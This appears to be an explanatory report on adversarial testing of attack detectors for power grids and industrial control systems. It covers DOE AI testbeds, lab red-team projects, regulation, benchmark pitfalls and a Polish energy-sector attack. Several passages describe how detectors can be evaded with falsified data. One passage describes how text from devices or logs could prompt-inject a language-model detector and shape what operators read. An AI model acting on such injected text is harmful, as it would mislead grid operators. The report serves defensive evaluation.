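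The scenario assumed a long outage, possibly without phones or the internet. This was difficult for detection tools, which normally depend on a working network and reliable power. The tools had to help utilities and emergency workers understand what an attack had affected and isolate networks during repairs. T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* describes how the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association tested a system of sensors and network monitoring that could show the state of the grid when its normal communications were down.

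Walter Weiss, who led the programme, told E&E News that he wanted to find the limits of the seven DARPA-funded projects being tested. Late in the exercise, the organisers launched a data-wiping attack that forced participants to rebuild many of their network configurations. CyberScoop reports that Weiss warned teams they would invite more trouble if they re-energised connections before securing them. Detection therefore has to continue during recovery, which is a particular problem for an anomaly detector because a partly rebuilt grid may look very different from the normal operation the detector learned.

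The data-wiping attack hit the equipment the defenders needed for the recovery. It tested whether their tools and procedures could cope with the damage, not whether a learned detector would classify carefully falsified data as normal. The programme's target was a recovery time, which can't be compared with a recall figure from a benchmark.

The US Department of Energy expanded DARPA's work into Liberty Eclipse, a continuing exercise that lets utility teams practise in an environment that closely resembles their own systems, according to Idaho National Laboratory. This realism makes the exercise valuable for training people, but measuring how easily an attacker could evade a detector would require separate, repeatable tests.

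### MITRE's evaluation with emulated Triton behaviour

In July 2021, the US non-profit MITRE published an evaluation of commercial detection products whose strength was its repeatability. The testers imitated the behaviour of Triton, malware discovered in 2017 that can disable the safety systems that shut down an industrial process in an emergency. MITRE chose Triton because these systems prevent some of the worst consequences of a failure. They described each action in the terms of ATT&CK for ICS, MITRE's catalogue of methods attackers have used against industrial systems.

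Armis, Claroty, Dragos, Microsoft and Taiwan's Institute for Information Industry submitted products and paid for MITRE's evaluation. MITRE divided the attack into 25 steps and 100 sub-steps and recorded each product's results for them, according to *Evaluating the ICS ATT&CK Evaluations* (Peterson, 2021). All five products detected the key elements of the attack.

MITRE did not rank the products, but a vendor could still use the results to rank them. *Microsoft scores highest in threat visibility coverage for MITRE ATT&CK for ICS* (pneray, 2021), a Microsoft blog post, claimed that Microsoft detected every major step and had visibility of 96% of the sub-steps, with fewer misses than any other vendor. Such a count weights every sub-step equally, although missing a change to a safety controller could matter far more than missing a routine network scan. It also does not show how many false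 alarms a product would raise in a working plant.

A single score would also hide the products' different strengths. Otis Alexander, who led the evaluation, told SC Media that some performed reliably in forensics or detection. He hoped all of them would get better at understanding industrial processes and configurations in detail, so they could recognise anomalies that signal an intrusion.

The testers emulated a known attack, Triton, and did not try to deceive any particular product. Triton had been public for more than three years, so vendors had had time to prepare. Peterson praises the rigour of the scenario and scoring but notes that the attackers used custom code for many steps that involved the controllers. They could have used the manufacturer's existing software, with less risk of detection. The results show that the products could recognise most of a documented attack, but not how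 well they would detect an attacker who used the manufacturer's software.

### AI models as attackers

AI models can now take over some of the red team's work. According to SUTD's *Cyber-Defence Exercise Incorporates Real Combat Intelligence for Realistic Training*, the organisers of CIDeX, a Singaporean exercise for defenders of critical infrastructure, simulated AI-designed attack paths through office networks and industrial testbeds. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes a test in which, the consultancy Booz Allen reported, AI models achieved all eight of its attack objectives on an isolated industrial testbed, pausing for human approval before any physical action. Booz Allen's test measured the models' ability to attack, not the robustness of a learned detector.

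## Government testbeds and rules for AI models in the energy sector

Exercises like those on SWaT need a plant, judges and teams of attackers, which few utilities could arrange for every model they consider. In 2026, the US Department of Energy introduced two platforms where utilities and vendors can run adversarial tests, and several of its national laboratories are developing red-team methods for AI on the grid. These programmes are voluntary, and the main rules and guidance on the subject do not require operators to test an attack detector against someone trying to deceive it.

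### Mjölnir: adversarial tests of uploaded models

The Department of Energy's cybersecurity office (CESER) and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed in April 2026. *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (Department of Energy, 2026) describes a platform where users upload a model and attack it in various ways. The results show how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely or to expose sensitive data, and how it performs during a failure or compromise.

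For an attack detector, unsafe behaviour would include missing an attack because someone has falsified the readings. Data exposure matters too, because a detector that leaked its training data could give a black-box attacker information they would otherwise have to get by eavesdropping on the plant. A test of performance under compromise might measure how many attacks a detector still catches after losing one of its data sources.

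Users can also compare models to see which is most robust and by what margin. The result depends on which attacks are used. Suppose model A misses 10% of the attacks on a fixed list and model B misses 20%. If an attacker then designs new attacks for each model, A might miss 90% and B only 40%, which reverses the ranking. Attacks can be very specific to a model. In Kravchik and colleagues' poisoning tests, the poison they calculated for an autoencoder never worked on a convolutional network. Uploading a model makes tailored attacks possible, but the Department has not said whether Mjölnir uses them.

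Mjölnir accepts models that support energy operations, planning and grid management. That description could include attack detectors, although the Department did not name them in its announcement.

Many utilities would depend on a vendor to upload the model. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory white paper on transmission and distribution companies, explains that large utilities may build their own AI tools or test several products, while smaller ones often buy a finished product. Smaller utilities also tend to lack the bargaining power to make a supplier change the product. They may not have the model file, and a poor test result would help them only if they could choose another product.

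### Stormbreaker: tests of language models and agents

In July 2026, the same partners released Stormbreaker, a testbed for large language models and for agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The Department of Energy argues in *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) that the performance of such a system depends on the model, the system's standing instructions, the user's prompts, any guidance on particular skills, the available tools and the environment. Traditional benchmarks, which give different models the same fixed challenges, are useful for comparing models. But because they vary only the model, they may not show how a system will perform in a changing control room.

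Stormbreaker offers two ways around this problem. In "configuration transfer", users change one or more components in a controlled experiment and measure the effect. Suppose an agent correctly explains 90% of the alarms from a simulated substation. If the tester removes only its access to the equipment logs and the success rate falls to 60%, the agent must have relied on the logs. An attacker who could falsify the logs would then be a serious threat, so the tester should try falsifying them next.

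With six components and three versions of each, changing one component at a time takes 13 runs, including the baseline, instead of the 729 needed to test every combination. However, it misses effects that appear only when changes are combined. For example, an agent might resist a misleading log message under its usual instructions and cope well with new instructions alone, yet fail when given both.

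In the other method, "limit discovery", testers make a scenario harder until the model fails. They might hide one falsified reading among 10 genuine ones, then among 100 and 1,000. The result is the point at which the model fails instead of a pass mark, so an operator can see how much margin remains.

Because language models can give different answers to the same question, a single failure doesn't establish that limit. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has a 41% chance of failing at least once in five attempts. The tester has to repeat each level and decide in advance what failure rate counts as the limit. The limit also applies only to the kind of difficulty tested. A model that handles 1,000 readings might still miss a false reading among ten if the attacker chose it carefully.

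The Department says operators can use Stormbreaker to assess how well AI supports defensive tasks or how an attacker could use AI. A model's skill at attacking a simulated substation would not show whether it can recognise a concealed attack on one.

The Department's announcements about the two testbeds don't list attacks, scores or users. Keeping the exact attacks confidential makes sense, because vendors could tune their models to a published list and attackers could learn from it. But a utility can't tell what a vendor's claim of a good result means without the threat model, the success rates and the false-positive rates. The Department could publish those without releasing the attacks.

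### Red-teaming detectors for solar panels and batteries

The MAGIC project (Mitigation via Analytics for Grid-Inverter Cybersecurity), led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is developing AI tools to detect attacks on groups of grid inverters and limit the effects. Inverters convert direct current from solar panels and batteries to alternating current for the grid. Owners or manufacturers can often update inverters remotely, and an intruder could use the same route.

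NRECA's *Tech Insights Project MAGIC*, an article from the association of US rural electric cooperatives, gives an example of this approach. If attackers control 30% of the inverters on a circuit, the other 70% could adjust their output to offset the disturbance. The detector must work out which inverters the attackers control, so its mistakes can directly affect the power supply. If false data made healthy inverters appear compromised, the remaining ones might correct a disturbance that didn't exist. The false short circuits that Khaw and colleagues designed also caused harm by provoking a response. A test of such a system should therefore measure the voltage and power flow resulting from an attack, as well as the detector's recall.

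The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), is working with Cornell Tech on the project's red-teaming. According to NLR's *Security of Artificial Intelligence*, they are developing a structured framework for finding flaws in the project's AI models, and the red team will work with the models' developers in a controlled environment. This should allow white-box tests, because the developers can supply the models' parameters. NRECA reports that the laboratory attacks simulated utility systems, while algorithms from Cornell and the University of Central Florida defend them.

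The project also aims to produce a reusable test harness, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Mitigation via Analytics for Inverter-Grid Cybersecurity (MAGIC)*. A harness is software that runs the same tests automatically on different detectors. If the partners release it along with the attacks, other researchers could repeat the tests. They can't fully repeat Khaw and colleagues' tests because the data is confidential.

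For the project's second phase, NLR plans hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which real equipment exchanges signals with a simulated grid. These tests can show whether a detector is too slow or too demanding for the device running it. MAGIC is due to run through 2026, but the project descriptions include no detection rates from either phase.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Supervisory Parameter Adjustment for Distribution Energy Storage (SPADES)* (2023) covers the predecessor project, which already combined hardware and red-team work. The project's plan called for an independent red team to stop a battery system from serving the grid by changing its control settings. The experiments tested a defensive controller that adapts to an attack, so they addressed recovery more than detector evasion.

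### Published results from the laboratories

Outside MAGIC, NREL has published adversarial tests of grid detectors. *Performance Evaluation of Vertical Federated Machine Learning Against Adversarial Threats* examines a detector that several sites train together without sharing their raw data. Each site runs a small neural network on its local measurements, and a further stage combines the outputs. The detector looks for falsified data in solar power control on a modified IEEE 13-bus test grid.

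The researchers attacked the trained local networks by blocking data, injecting false data and replaying old data. The damage depended on the attack, on whether the detector only recognised attacks or also identified their type, and on the pooling method, which reduced several values to their maximum or average. Pooling matters because an attack can change the maximum more than the average. If three values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, for example, reducing the largest to 0.1 lowers the maximum from 0.9 to 0.2 but the average only from 0.4 to about 0.13. The maximum may also change more when an attacker raises a small value to cause a false alarm.

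The attacks also increased the time the detector needed for each prediction. Recall and precision don't measure this delay, but it could matter as much as a missed attack where equipment has to respond within a fraction of a second.

Chen, Nguyen and Hassanaly (2024), in *Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Proactive False Data Injection Detection*, trained an attacker and a defender against each other using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error according to a reward. The defender therefore trains on attacks that keep changing instead of a fixed set of examples. The NREL researchers report that their defender could handle continuously varying attacks it had no prior knowledge of. This addresses a weakness of the retraining that Anthi and colleagues tried, in which the attacker didn't adapt to the new classifier. An operator would still need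 to test the finished detector against an attacker that wasn't used in training, because the defender may have learned to detect only the kinds of attack its training opponent produced.

### Test grids and emulated systems

Idaho National Laboratory can test equipment on a full-scale power grid that operates at up to 138 kilovolts, roughly ten times the voltage of the lines in DARPA's Plum Island exercise. *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025) describes the laboratory's plans to test AI on this grid. TAIGR (Testing for AI Grid Resilience) is a voluntary programme in which utilities, suppliers, regulators and researchers agree on test procedures. It is modelled on an existing Department of Energy programme that examines industrial control equipment for vulnerabilities.

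At TAIGR's opening workshop in 2025, many vendors acknowledged that they had no systematic way to assess the risks of the AI tools they wanted to sell. The laboratory and its industry partners then started AMARANTH, a project to examine weaknesses in the data, design and implementation of AI systems. Its scope includes both deliberate attacks and plausible but wrong advice to operators. Huffman gives no test results, and in August 2025 the working groups still had to develop their procedures. Tests on a full-scale grid could show what a wrong decision does to real equipment, but they are too slow and expensive to repeat the thousands of times that an evasion search may need.

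Sandia National Laboratories' STAISYS project connects AI tools to emulated energy systems and simulates attacks on them at scale. One of its aims is to produce statistical estimates of the effects and their uncertainty, according to the laboratory's *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*. Such estimates were missing from Erba, Murillo and colleagues' emulation, which had only one result for each combination of disturbance and concealment.

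STAISYS is part of AI-FORTS, a Department of Energy programme that covers threats from AI, the use of AI for defence, and the protection of AI itself. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure* dates the programme to 2024.

### C2E2, a language model that assists grid defenders

Sandia also develops detectors under AI-FORTS. Its C2E2 project (Communications and Cybersecurity for the Energy Edge) uses a language model to prepare grid data for a conventional machine-learning model, which then decides whether an attack is under way and where. Lead researcher Georgios Fragkos says in Sandia Lab News' *Fighting AI with AI to keep the lights on* (2026) that earlier models struggled to detect attacks that kept readings within normal ranges, and that locating an attack was even harder. Preparing the data by hand took about 90% of a two-month process that reached 85%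 detection accuracy. With the language model, training takes a couple of hours.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Using words to look for glitches* describes the experiment behind the method. The researchers simulated an attack on a distribution network with 123 buses, 45 rooftop solar systems and 19 electric vehicles. The attack targeted the controls that solar inverters use to respond to high voltage. The researchers turned the data on each device and its connections into text. A line might read "Inverter 12 connects to bus 48 and reports a voltage 2% above normal." The language model converted the text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Two different classifiers then used the embeddings to recognise the attack and find the affected point on the network.

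The Department of Energy says in *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) that C2E2 detects and locates threats with 95% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without recall, a false-positive rate and the share of attacks in the test data. If the detector flagged 5% of normal samples as attacks and made one decision a minute, it would raise 72 false alarms a day. The improvement from 85% to 95% may also compare two different measures, since Sandia gives the 85% figure for detection alone.

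The accuracy figure also doesn't come from an operating grid. In July 2026, Fragkos described a trial with a utility as a future step, although the Department writes that C2E2 "enables utility operators" to find attacks. Before a trial, he wants to deal with hallucinations, which are false or invented output from the language model. These could make the detector miss an attack or report one that doesn't exist.

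An attacker could cause similar errors on purpose. Adding a language model gives testers several new inputs to examine, besides the measurements that any detector receives:

| Input | What an attacker might falsify | What a tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements written as text | A value, its unit or its format | Whether a harmful change alters the embedding enough for the classifier to notice |
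| Description of the network | Which devices connect to each other | Whether the detector misses the attack or reports the wrong location |
| Text from devices and logs | Names, status messages or comments | Whether wording alone changes the verdict while the physical data stay the same |
| The language model | The model file or an update to it | Whether the detector still catches attacks that it caught before the update |

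The network description needs particular attention. In the calculations behind false data injection, a wrong entry in the grid model can spoil the estimate even when every meter is accurate. Similarly, a network description that lists an inverter on the wrong bus could send the repair crew to the wrong place, even when every voltage reading is correct.

Text from devices also creates a risk of prompt injection, in which a language model treats text in its input data as an instruction. The risk seems limited while C2E2 uses the model only to produce embeddings for a classifier. It would grow if the model wrote text for operators, because an attacker might influence what they read. ExecutiveGov reports that the team plans to explore language models for impact assessments over the coming year, and Sandia's follow-on project, GANDALF, is to add written explanations. Testers should therefore check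 the explanation as well as the detection result, because a reassuring explanation could lead an operator to ignore a correct alarm.

### CIP-015 and monitoring inside the network

Stewart and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that AI was not widely regulated in the electric sector, and they expected standards to lag behind adoption. Existing cybersecurity rules apply to some detectors, whether or not they use AI.

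The most relevant US rule is CIP-015-1, a mandatory standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the high-voltage grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved it in June 2025. It requires utilities to monitor traffic inside the protected networks of their more important control systems, because an intruder who has passed the outer defences may otherwise move around unseen. Utilities must collect data on connections, devices and communications, detect anomalous activity, and evaluate it to decide how to respond. They must comply by October 2028 at control centres and by October 2030 at other covered sites. The Commission also ordered NERC to extend the monitoring to certain access-control systems outside the protected perimeter.

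The standard lets the utility choose its detection method, which could be hand-written rules or a learned model. It sets no minimum recall or limit on false alarms, and it requires no adversarial testing. An auditor can therefore find that a utility has a working process for detecting anomalies without learning how easily an attacker could evade it.

CIP-015 requires utilities to protect the monitoring data they collect against unauthorised deletion or modification. This would make it harder to poison a detector by corrupting archived data later used for training, but an attacker could still send misleading traffic for the monitoring system to record. The standard covers network activity but not whether process values are plausible, so a network monitor could miss a falsified voltage in an otherwise normal message. Most local distribution networks, where rooftop solar panels connect, fall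 outside NERC's standards.

### The cybersecurity exception in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures against data poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't prescribe a particular adversarial test, but providers would find it difficult to show that a system resists evasion without testing it against evasion attacks.

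An attack detector's purpose determines whether it has to meet these requirements. The Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, which helps courts and regulators interpret the Act, describes safety components as systems that directly protect physical infrastructure, people or property, and gives water pressure monitoring as an example. It excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A program that only searches network traffic for intruders would therefore normally not have to meet the high-risk requirements, even in a power station.

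The exception is less clear for detectors that monitor process values. A reconstruction-based detector responds to an unusual tank level whether an intruder or a broken valve caused it. If the operator also relies on it to prevent an overflow, its purpose is no longer solely cybersecurity, and Article 15 might apply. Whether the exception covers a detector could therefore depend on how its provider describes its intended use. This gives providers a reason to market it as a security product, although the physical consequences of evading it would be the same under either description.

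The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Act also requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as a systemic risk, by their providers. A detector built on such a model might benefit indirectly, but the tests are meant to find large-scale risks from the model itself. They don't have to cover falsified grid data or the classifier that makes the final decision.

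### Voluntary guidance and pending legislation

Of these documents, the joint guidance that CISA and allied agencies issued in December 2025 applies most directly to a plant operator's daily work. It advises operators to understand the risks of AI, assess whether a particular use justifies them, establish governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a safe fallback. It warns against using language models for safety decisions in OT. C2E2 would fit this advice as long as a person decides how to respond to its alarms. Sandia's CyPhyAI project, which is meant to recommend responses or carry them out autonomously, would need much stronger evidence of robustness, because there might be no one to stop a wrong response in time.

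The guidance has no legal force. Operators can use it to demand test results from vendors before signing a contract, but the smaller utilities that Stewart and colleagues describe may not be able to insist.

In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for measuring the hacking ability of advanced US AI models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The results might help testers decide how capable an attacker to assume, but the framework doesn't test attack detectors. Congress may yet add requirements. MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026) listed several bipartisan bills on the cybersecurity of energy infrastructure as pending in November 2026.

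## Why a benchmark result may not hold on an operating grid

CIP-015 requires utilities to detect anomalies but sets no minimum recall, so a utility choosing a detector may have little evidence except the vendor's benchmark scores. Such a score depends on which attacks the test contained, when researchers recorded the data and how they counted a success. On a working grid, attacks are much rarer than in a test set, and the network keeps changing.

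### Attack types missing from the training data

Researchers often split a data set at random into training and test samples. A classifier trained on labelled attacks is then tested on the same kinds of attack, whereas an intruder may try something new. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters in *A False Sense of Security?*, using 274,628 network packets from a small gas pipeline with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. About 22% of the packets belonged to attacks, which were of 35 types in seven categories.

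The researchers tested three classifiers from an earlier study: a random forest, a support vector machine, and an LSTM that reads each sequence forwards and backwards. They removed one attack category at a time from the training data, retrained the classifiers, and measured their recall on the missing category.

The random forest detected 97.8% of the commands that changed the plant's parameters, such as a set point, but only 2.2% when it trained without those attacks. For commands that changed the state of equipment, the LSTM's recall fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. The paper's abstract gives a different range for the worst cases, 3.2% to 14.7%. Precision barely changed, and generally rose slightly for the random forest and the support vector machine, so a tester who looked only at precision would have missed the drop in recall.

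The classifiers did recognise some attacks they had not trained on. The random forest and the LSTM detected practically all the packets in a category left out of training that used abnormal function codes, the numbers that specify what a Modbus device should do. A category that stayed in the training data also used codes that never occur in normal traffic. When the researchers left out single attack types, the classifiers still caught false pressure readings of 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, but their recall dropped sharply on a similar attack whose values, such as 7.52, were mostly within the plant's normal range.

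In a second experiment, each classifier trained on only one category of attack. A random forest trained only on the simpler false readings detected 55.0% of the more complex ones. One trained on every category except the complex ones detected 55.8%, so the other five categories added almost nothing. Kus and colleagues conclude that the classifiers mostly learned the signatures of particular attacks rather than how the plant normally behaves.

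Leaving a single attack type out of the training data can still make a detector look better than it is. Several of the parameter attacks come in pairs that manipulate the same value, and a classifier trained on one attack in a pair could often detect the other. A tester should therefore leave out all the attacks on the same value together.

The study covers one small plant and three classifiers. Kus and colleagues also could not obtain four other detectors from their authors, or reproduce the published results when they rebuilt the detectors themselves. Detectors that train only on normal data cannot memorise attacks in this way, but attack data may still influence them. For example, Ozbek and colleagues used labelled SWaT attacks to choose each detector's alarm threshold. Anthi and colleagues and Mutua and colleagues tested grid classifiers that do learn from labelled attacks, so those classifiers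 could have the same weakness as the pipeline classifiers.

### Training and test periods that differ

Normal operation can also change between the training and test periods. Turrin, Erba and colleagues (2020), in *A Statistical Analysis Framework for ICS Process Datasets*, compared the two periods in three standard data sets after removing the attacks. For each sensor, they calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov score:

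D = the largest value of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| over all x

Here F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of readings at or below x in the two periods. If a tank level is at or below 0.5 for 50% of the training period but 80% of the test period, D is at least 0.30. The researchers counted a sensor as stable if D was below 0.20 and a further condition on statistical significance was met.

They also compared equipment states, meaning the combined settings of all the pumps and valves at one moment. Three pumps that can each be on or off have eight possible states.

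| Data set | Sensors with similar readings in both periods | Test-period states that also occur in training |
|---|---|---|
| BATADAL (simulated) | 30 of 31 | 97% |
| WADI (testbed) | 69 of 84 | 83% |
| SWaT (testbed) | 6 of 25 | 53% |

Nearly half the equipment states in the SWaT test period never occurred in the training data. Some of these unseen states may come from the attacks, because the paper describes removing attacks only for the comparison of readings. That share also counts each state once, however long it lasted.

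The differences were larger over longer intervals. None of SWaT's 25 sensors had similar readings in the 2015 training data and in recordings from May 2020. Turrin and colleagues suggest that researchers may have used the testbed differently by then, or that the sensors had aged.

A benchmark score can be too low or too high depending on how much the training and test periods differ. On SWaT, normal states that are missing from the training data can cause false alarms that a longer training period might have prevented. On BATADAL, the two periods are so alike that the detector is tested on little of the change that would occur in service. A random split, like the one Ozbek and colleagues used for most of their detectors, hides the effect of change over time because the training and test sets then cover the same periods.

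Ozbek and colleagues' eleven detectors had F1 scores between 0.73 and 0.88 on SWaT when trained on clean data. *Detection of Cyber Attacks in Critical Infrastructure Systems Using Deep Learning Approaches*, which compared neural networks on six data sets, reported a best F1 of only 0.509 on SWaT. The random split can't fully explain the gap, because Ozbek and colleagues' LSTM autoencoder scored 0.88 on data in chronological order. The neural networks' best scores also varied across the other data sets, from 0.620 on BATADAL to almost 1.000 on three others. A vendor's claim of 99% therefore means little unless the vendor names the data set and explains how it split the data.

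### Counting samples or counting attacks

Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier work in which the ranking of detectors changed with the metric, the tuning and the test procedure. To see how the metric can reverse a ranking, suppose a test contains one nine-hour attack and four 15-minute attacks, 600 minutes in total. Detector A flags every minute of the long attack and misses the others. Detector B flags three minutes of each attack, starting two minutes after it begins. Neither raises a false alarm. Detector A ranks higher by the share of attack minutes flagged (90% against 2.5%), but Detector B ranks higher by the number of attacks detected (five against one).

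| | Minutes flagged | Recall per sample | F1 | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 540 | 90% | 0.95 | 1 of 5 |
| Detector B | 15 | 2.5% | 0.05 | 5 of 5 |

Detector A wins easily on F1, but most operators would prefer Detector B because it gives early warning of every attack.

Counting detected attacks can also mislead if one flagged sample is enough for an attack to count as detected. A detector that flags 1% of samples at random would then "detect" a ten-minute attack 99.8% of the time in data sampled once per second. To expose such a detector, the tester also has to report the number of separate false alarms per day. The false-positive rate isn't enough because 60 false flags within one minute interrupt an operator once, while 60 spread over a day could interrupt the operator 60 times.

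Tuning can produce a good score by luck when a test contains few attacks. Suppose a vendor tries 20 configurations on a test with five attacks, and each configuration has a 50% chance of catching any given attack. If the results are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one configuration catches all five. Ozbek and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing their final configurations before using the test set.

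Benchmark labels can also be wrong. Some SWaT attacks didn't work as intended but are still labeled as attacks, and some recorded start and end times are inaccurate. A detector that correctly treats an undisturbed plant as normal then loses recall.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Precision depends on the detector's recall R, its false-positive rate F and the share of samples that are attacks, p:

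precision = R·p / (R·p + F·(1 − p))

The autoencoder that Erba and colleagues tested on WADI recordings had a recall of 0.68 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. If 12.14% of samples were attacks, as in Ozbek and colleagues' SWaT pool, its precision would be 0.0826 / (0.0826 + 0.0088), or about 90%. The table uses the same detector and varies only the share of attacks.

| Share of attack samples | Example | Precision |
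|---|---|---|
| 12.14% | SWaT test pool | 90% |
| 1% | About 14 minutes of attack a day | 41% |
| 0.05% | One attack of 4 hours 40 minutes a year | 3.5% |
| 0.001% | One attack of about five minutes a year | 0.07% |

In the last row, only about one flag in 1,470 marks a real attack. The detector still distinguishes attacks from normal operation as well as before, but it now examines so much normal data that false flags far outnumber real ones.

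At one decision a second, the detector's 864 or so false flags a day would form a single alarm of about 14 minutes if they came in a row. Operators can suppress isolated flags by requiring several in succession before raising an alarm. If false flags were independent, three in a row would occur less than once in ten days. But a drifting sensor or an unfamiliar equipment state can cause a long run of false flags, which this rule wouldn't suppress.

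If the operator wants half of all flags to be genuine when one sample in 100,000 is an attack, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0007%, or one false flag every 1.7 days. SWaT's seven days of normal operation would contain about four such flags, too few to set the threshold reliably or check that it works.

Each false alarm also takes time to investigate. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) explain in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* that learned detectors do not identify which sensor or actuator an attacker has manipulated, so operators find it hard to diagnose the cause. If each alarm takes 20 minutes, 24 alarms a day would occupy one person for an eight-hour shift.

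### What a higher threshold gives the attacker

The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, but this lets an attacker change readings by a larger amount without being detected. In the three-bus example, an attacker who falsifies only meter 1 can change its reading by up to 0.017 when the threshold is 0.010. If the operator doubles the threshold to 0.020, the limit rises to 0.035.

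For a detector that averages squared errors over n sensors, the relation is a square root. If every other sensor matches its reproduction exactly, the falsified one can differ from its own by up to

√(n × threshold)

With three sensors and a threshold of 0.020, the limit is 0.24. Quadrupling the threshold to 0.080 doubles the limit to 0.49.

The cumulative sum offers a better trade-off between false alarms and undetected deviation during a long attack, because its threshold adds only once to the total deviation an attacker can achieve. If the threshold is 1 and the test subtracts a δ of 0.05 at each step, an attacker can reach a total deviation of 6 over 100 steps without raising an alarm. Doubling the threshold raises that total only to 7. The operator can therefore raise the threshold to reduce false alarms without allowing much more deviation, provided that δ stays the same.

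If an attacker can inject false data of the form a = Hc, no threshold limits the attack, and lowering the threshold would only add false alarms.

### What changes on a working grid

Most of the testbeds and simulations in these studies have a fixed layout. On a grid, operators regularly connect and disconnect lines, which can affect both the detector and the attacker.

In the three-bus example, the true readings are 0.10, 0.04 and 0.06. If the operators open the line between buses 1 and 2 while the power entering and leaving the grid at each bus stays the same, the readings change to 0.16, −0.02 and 0. A bad-data check that still uses the old layout then computes a residual of about 0.104, more than ten times the threshold of 0.010, and raises a false alarm.

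If the operators have updated the model but the attacker hasn't, the change exposes the attack. The attacker adds 0.02 to meters 1 and 3 as before, but meter 3 now reports a flow on a disconnected line. The residual is 0.02, twice the threshold. However, an attacker who knows about the switching can now succeed by falsifying meter 1 alone, because no other meter depends on the first angle. Meter 1's security index has fallen from 2 to 1.

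Other features of a grid can also work in both directions:

| Feature | How it can weaken a detector | How it can hinder an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Seasons | Winter demand looks abnormal to a detector trained in summer | Readings replayed from another season may not fit |
| Solar and wind power | Rapid changes in output provide cover for false readings | The attacker has to predict those changes to keep false readings plausible |
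| Missing data | Filling gaps with the last value produces frozen readings | Gaps at many sites at once attract attention |
| Few sensors | Fewer readings can contradict a false one | The attacker also has less information about the grid |
| Operators | They may start to ignore alarms after many false ones | They can telephone a site or notice an implausible value |
| Backup protection | It can mask the effects of an attack that the detector should have caught | A second relay can disconnect a fault that the first one ignores |

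A detector needs at least a year of data to cover every season. Of the three standard data sets, only BATADAL, which is simulated, is that long.

Inverters also change how much current flows in a short circuit. A conventional generator can feed several times its rated current into a fault, while an inverter's electronics usually keep the current much closer to its rated value. If a relay detector like the one Khaw and colleagues tested was trained on faults near a conventional power station, it might reject a real fault fed by solar panels. But a detector designed for inverters could catch an attacker who faked a very high current, because such a reading would be less plausible near solar panels.

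Backup protection helps mainly when false data stop a relay from tripping. A second relay with its own measurements can then clear the fault, usually after a short delay. If false data make a relay trip wrongly, as in Khaw and colleagues' tests, the line is out of service before backup protection can help. Transmission operators generally plan for the loss of any one line, so an attacker would usually have to cause several wrong trips at about the same time to cut power to a larger area.

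### The attack on Polish energy sites

The assumptions behind these tests can be checked against a real attack. In its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026, Poland's computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, describes coordinated sabotage on 29 December 2025. The attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers.

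The attackers entered the wind and solar farms' networks through internet-facing remote-access devices that did not require a second authentication factor. Many of the devices behind them still had default passwords. The attackers damaged the controllers that connect the sites to the distribution operators, so the operators could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely. The farms kept generating electricity, and CERT Polska found that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped.

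At the large heat and power plant, security software on the office computers and servers detected and blocked data-wiping malware. This detection succeeded in the field, but the software looked for malicious activity on computers, not for anomalies in the physical process.

A smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people, came under attack the same morning. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intrusion to one of the wind farms. From there, the attacker reached the plant through a private mobile network that the distribution operator used to communicate with remote sites. After a week of reconnaissance, the attacker stopped the plant's controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Staff restored the controllers from backups, and customers lost neither heat nor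 electricity.

The attackers did not need the methods that the concealment studies test. The accounts of the wind and solar farms and of the smaller plant don't describe false sensor readings meant to deceive a detector. The turbine's shutdown was obvious, so the operators would have learned little from a detector that monitors process values.

However, the operators did not know what had caused the shutdown. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, and the plant first attributed the shutdown to a mistake by the contractors' engineers. The plant reported the event for information only, and CERT Polska investigated because it knew of similar events. A detector that could tell an intrusion from an engineering error would have been useful even after the turbine had stopped.

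An earlier warning might also have been possible. The attacker scanned the plant's internal network on 21 December, eight days before the shutdown, and connected to three of its controllers on 25 December, both times through a controller that the plant used to communicate with the distribution operator. A network detector might have flagged this activity as unusual. A detector of process values would probably have found nothing, because the report describes no disturbance to the process until 29 December. CERT Polska recommends monitoring such connections for departures from expected traffic and including private mobile networks in red-team exercises.

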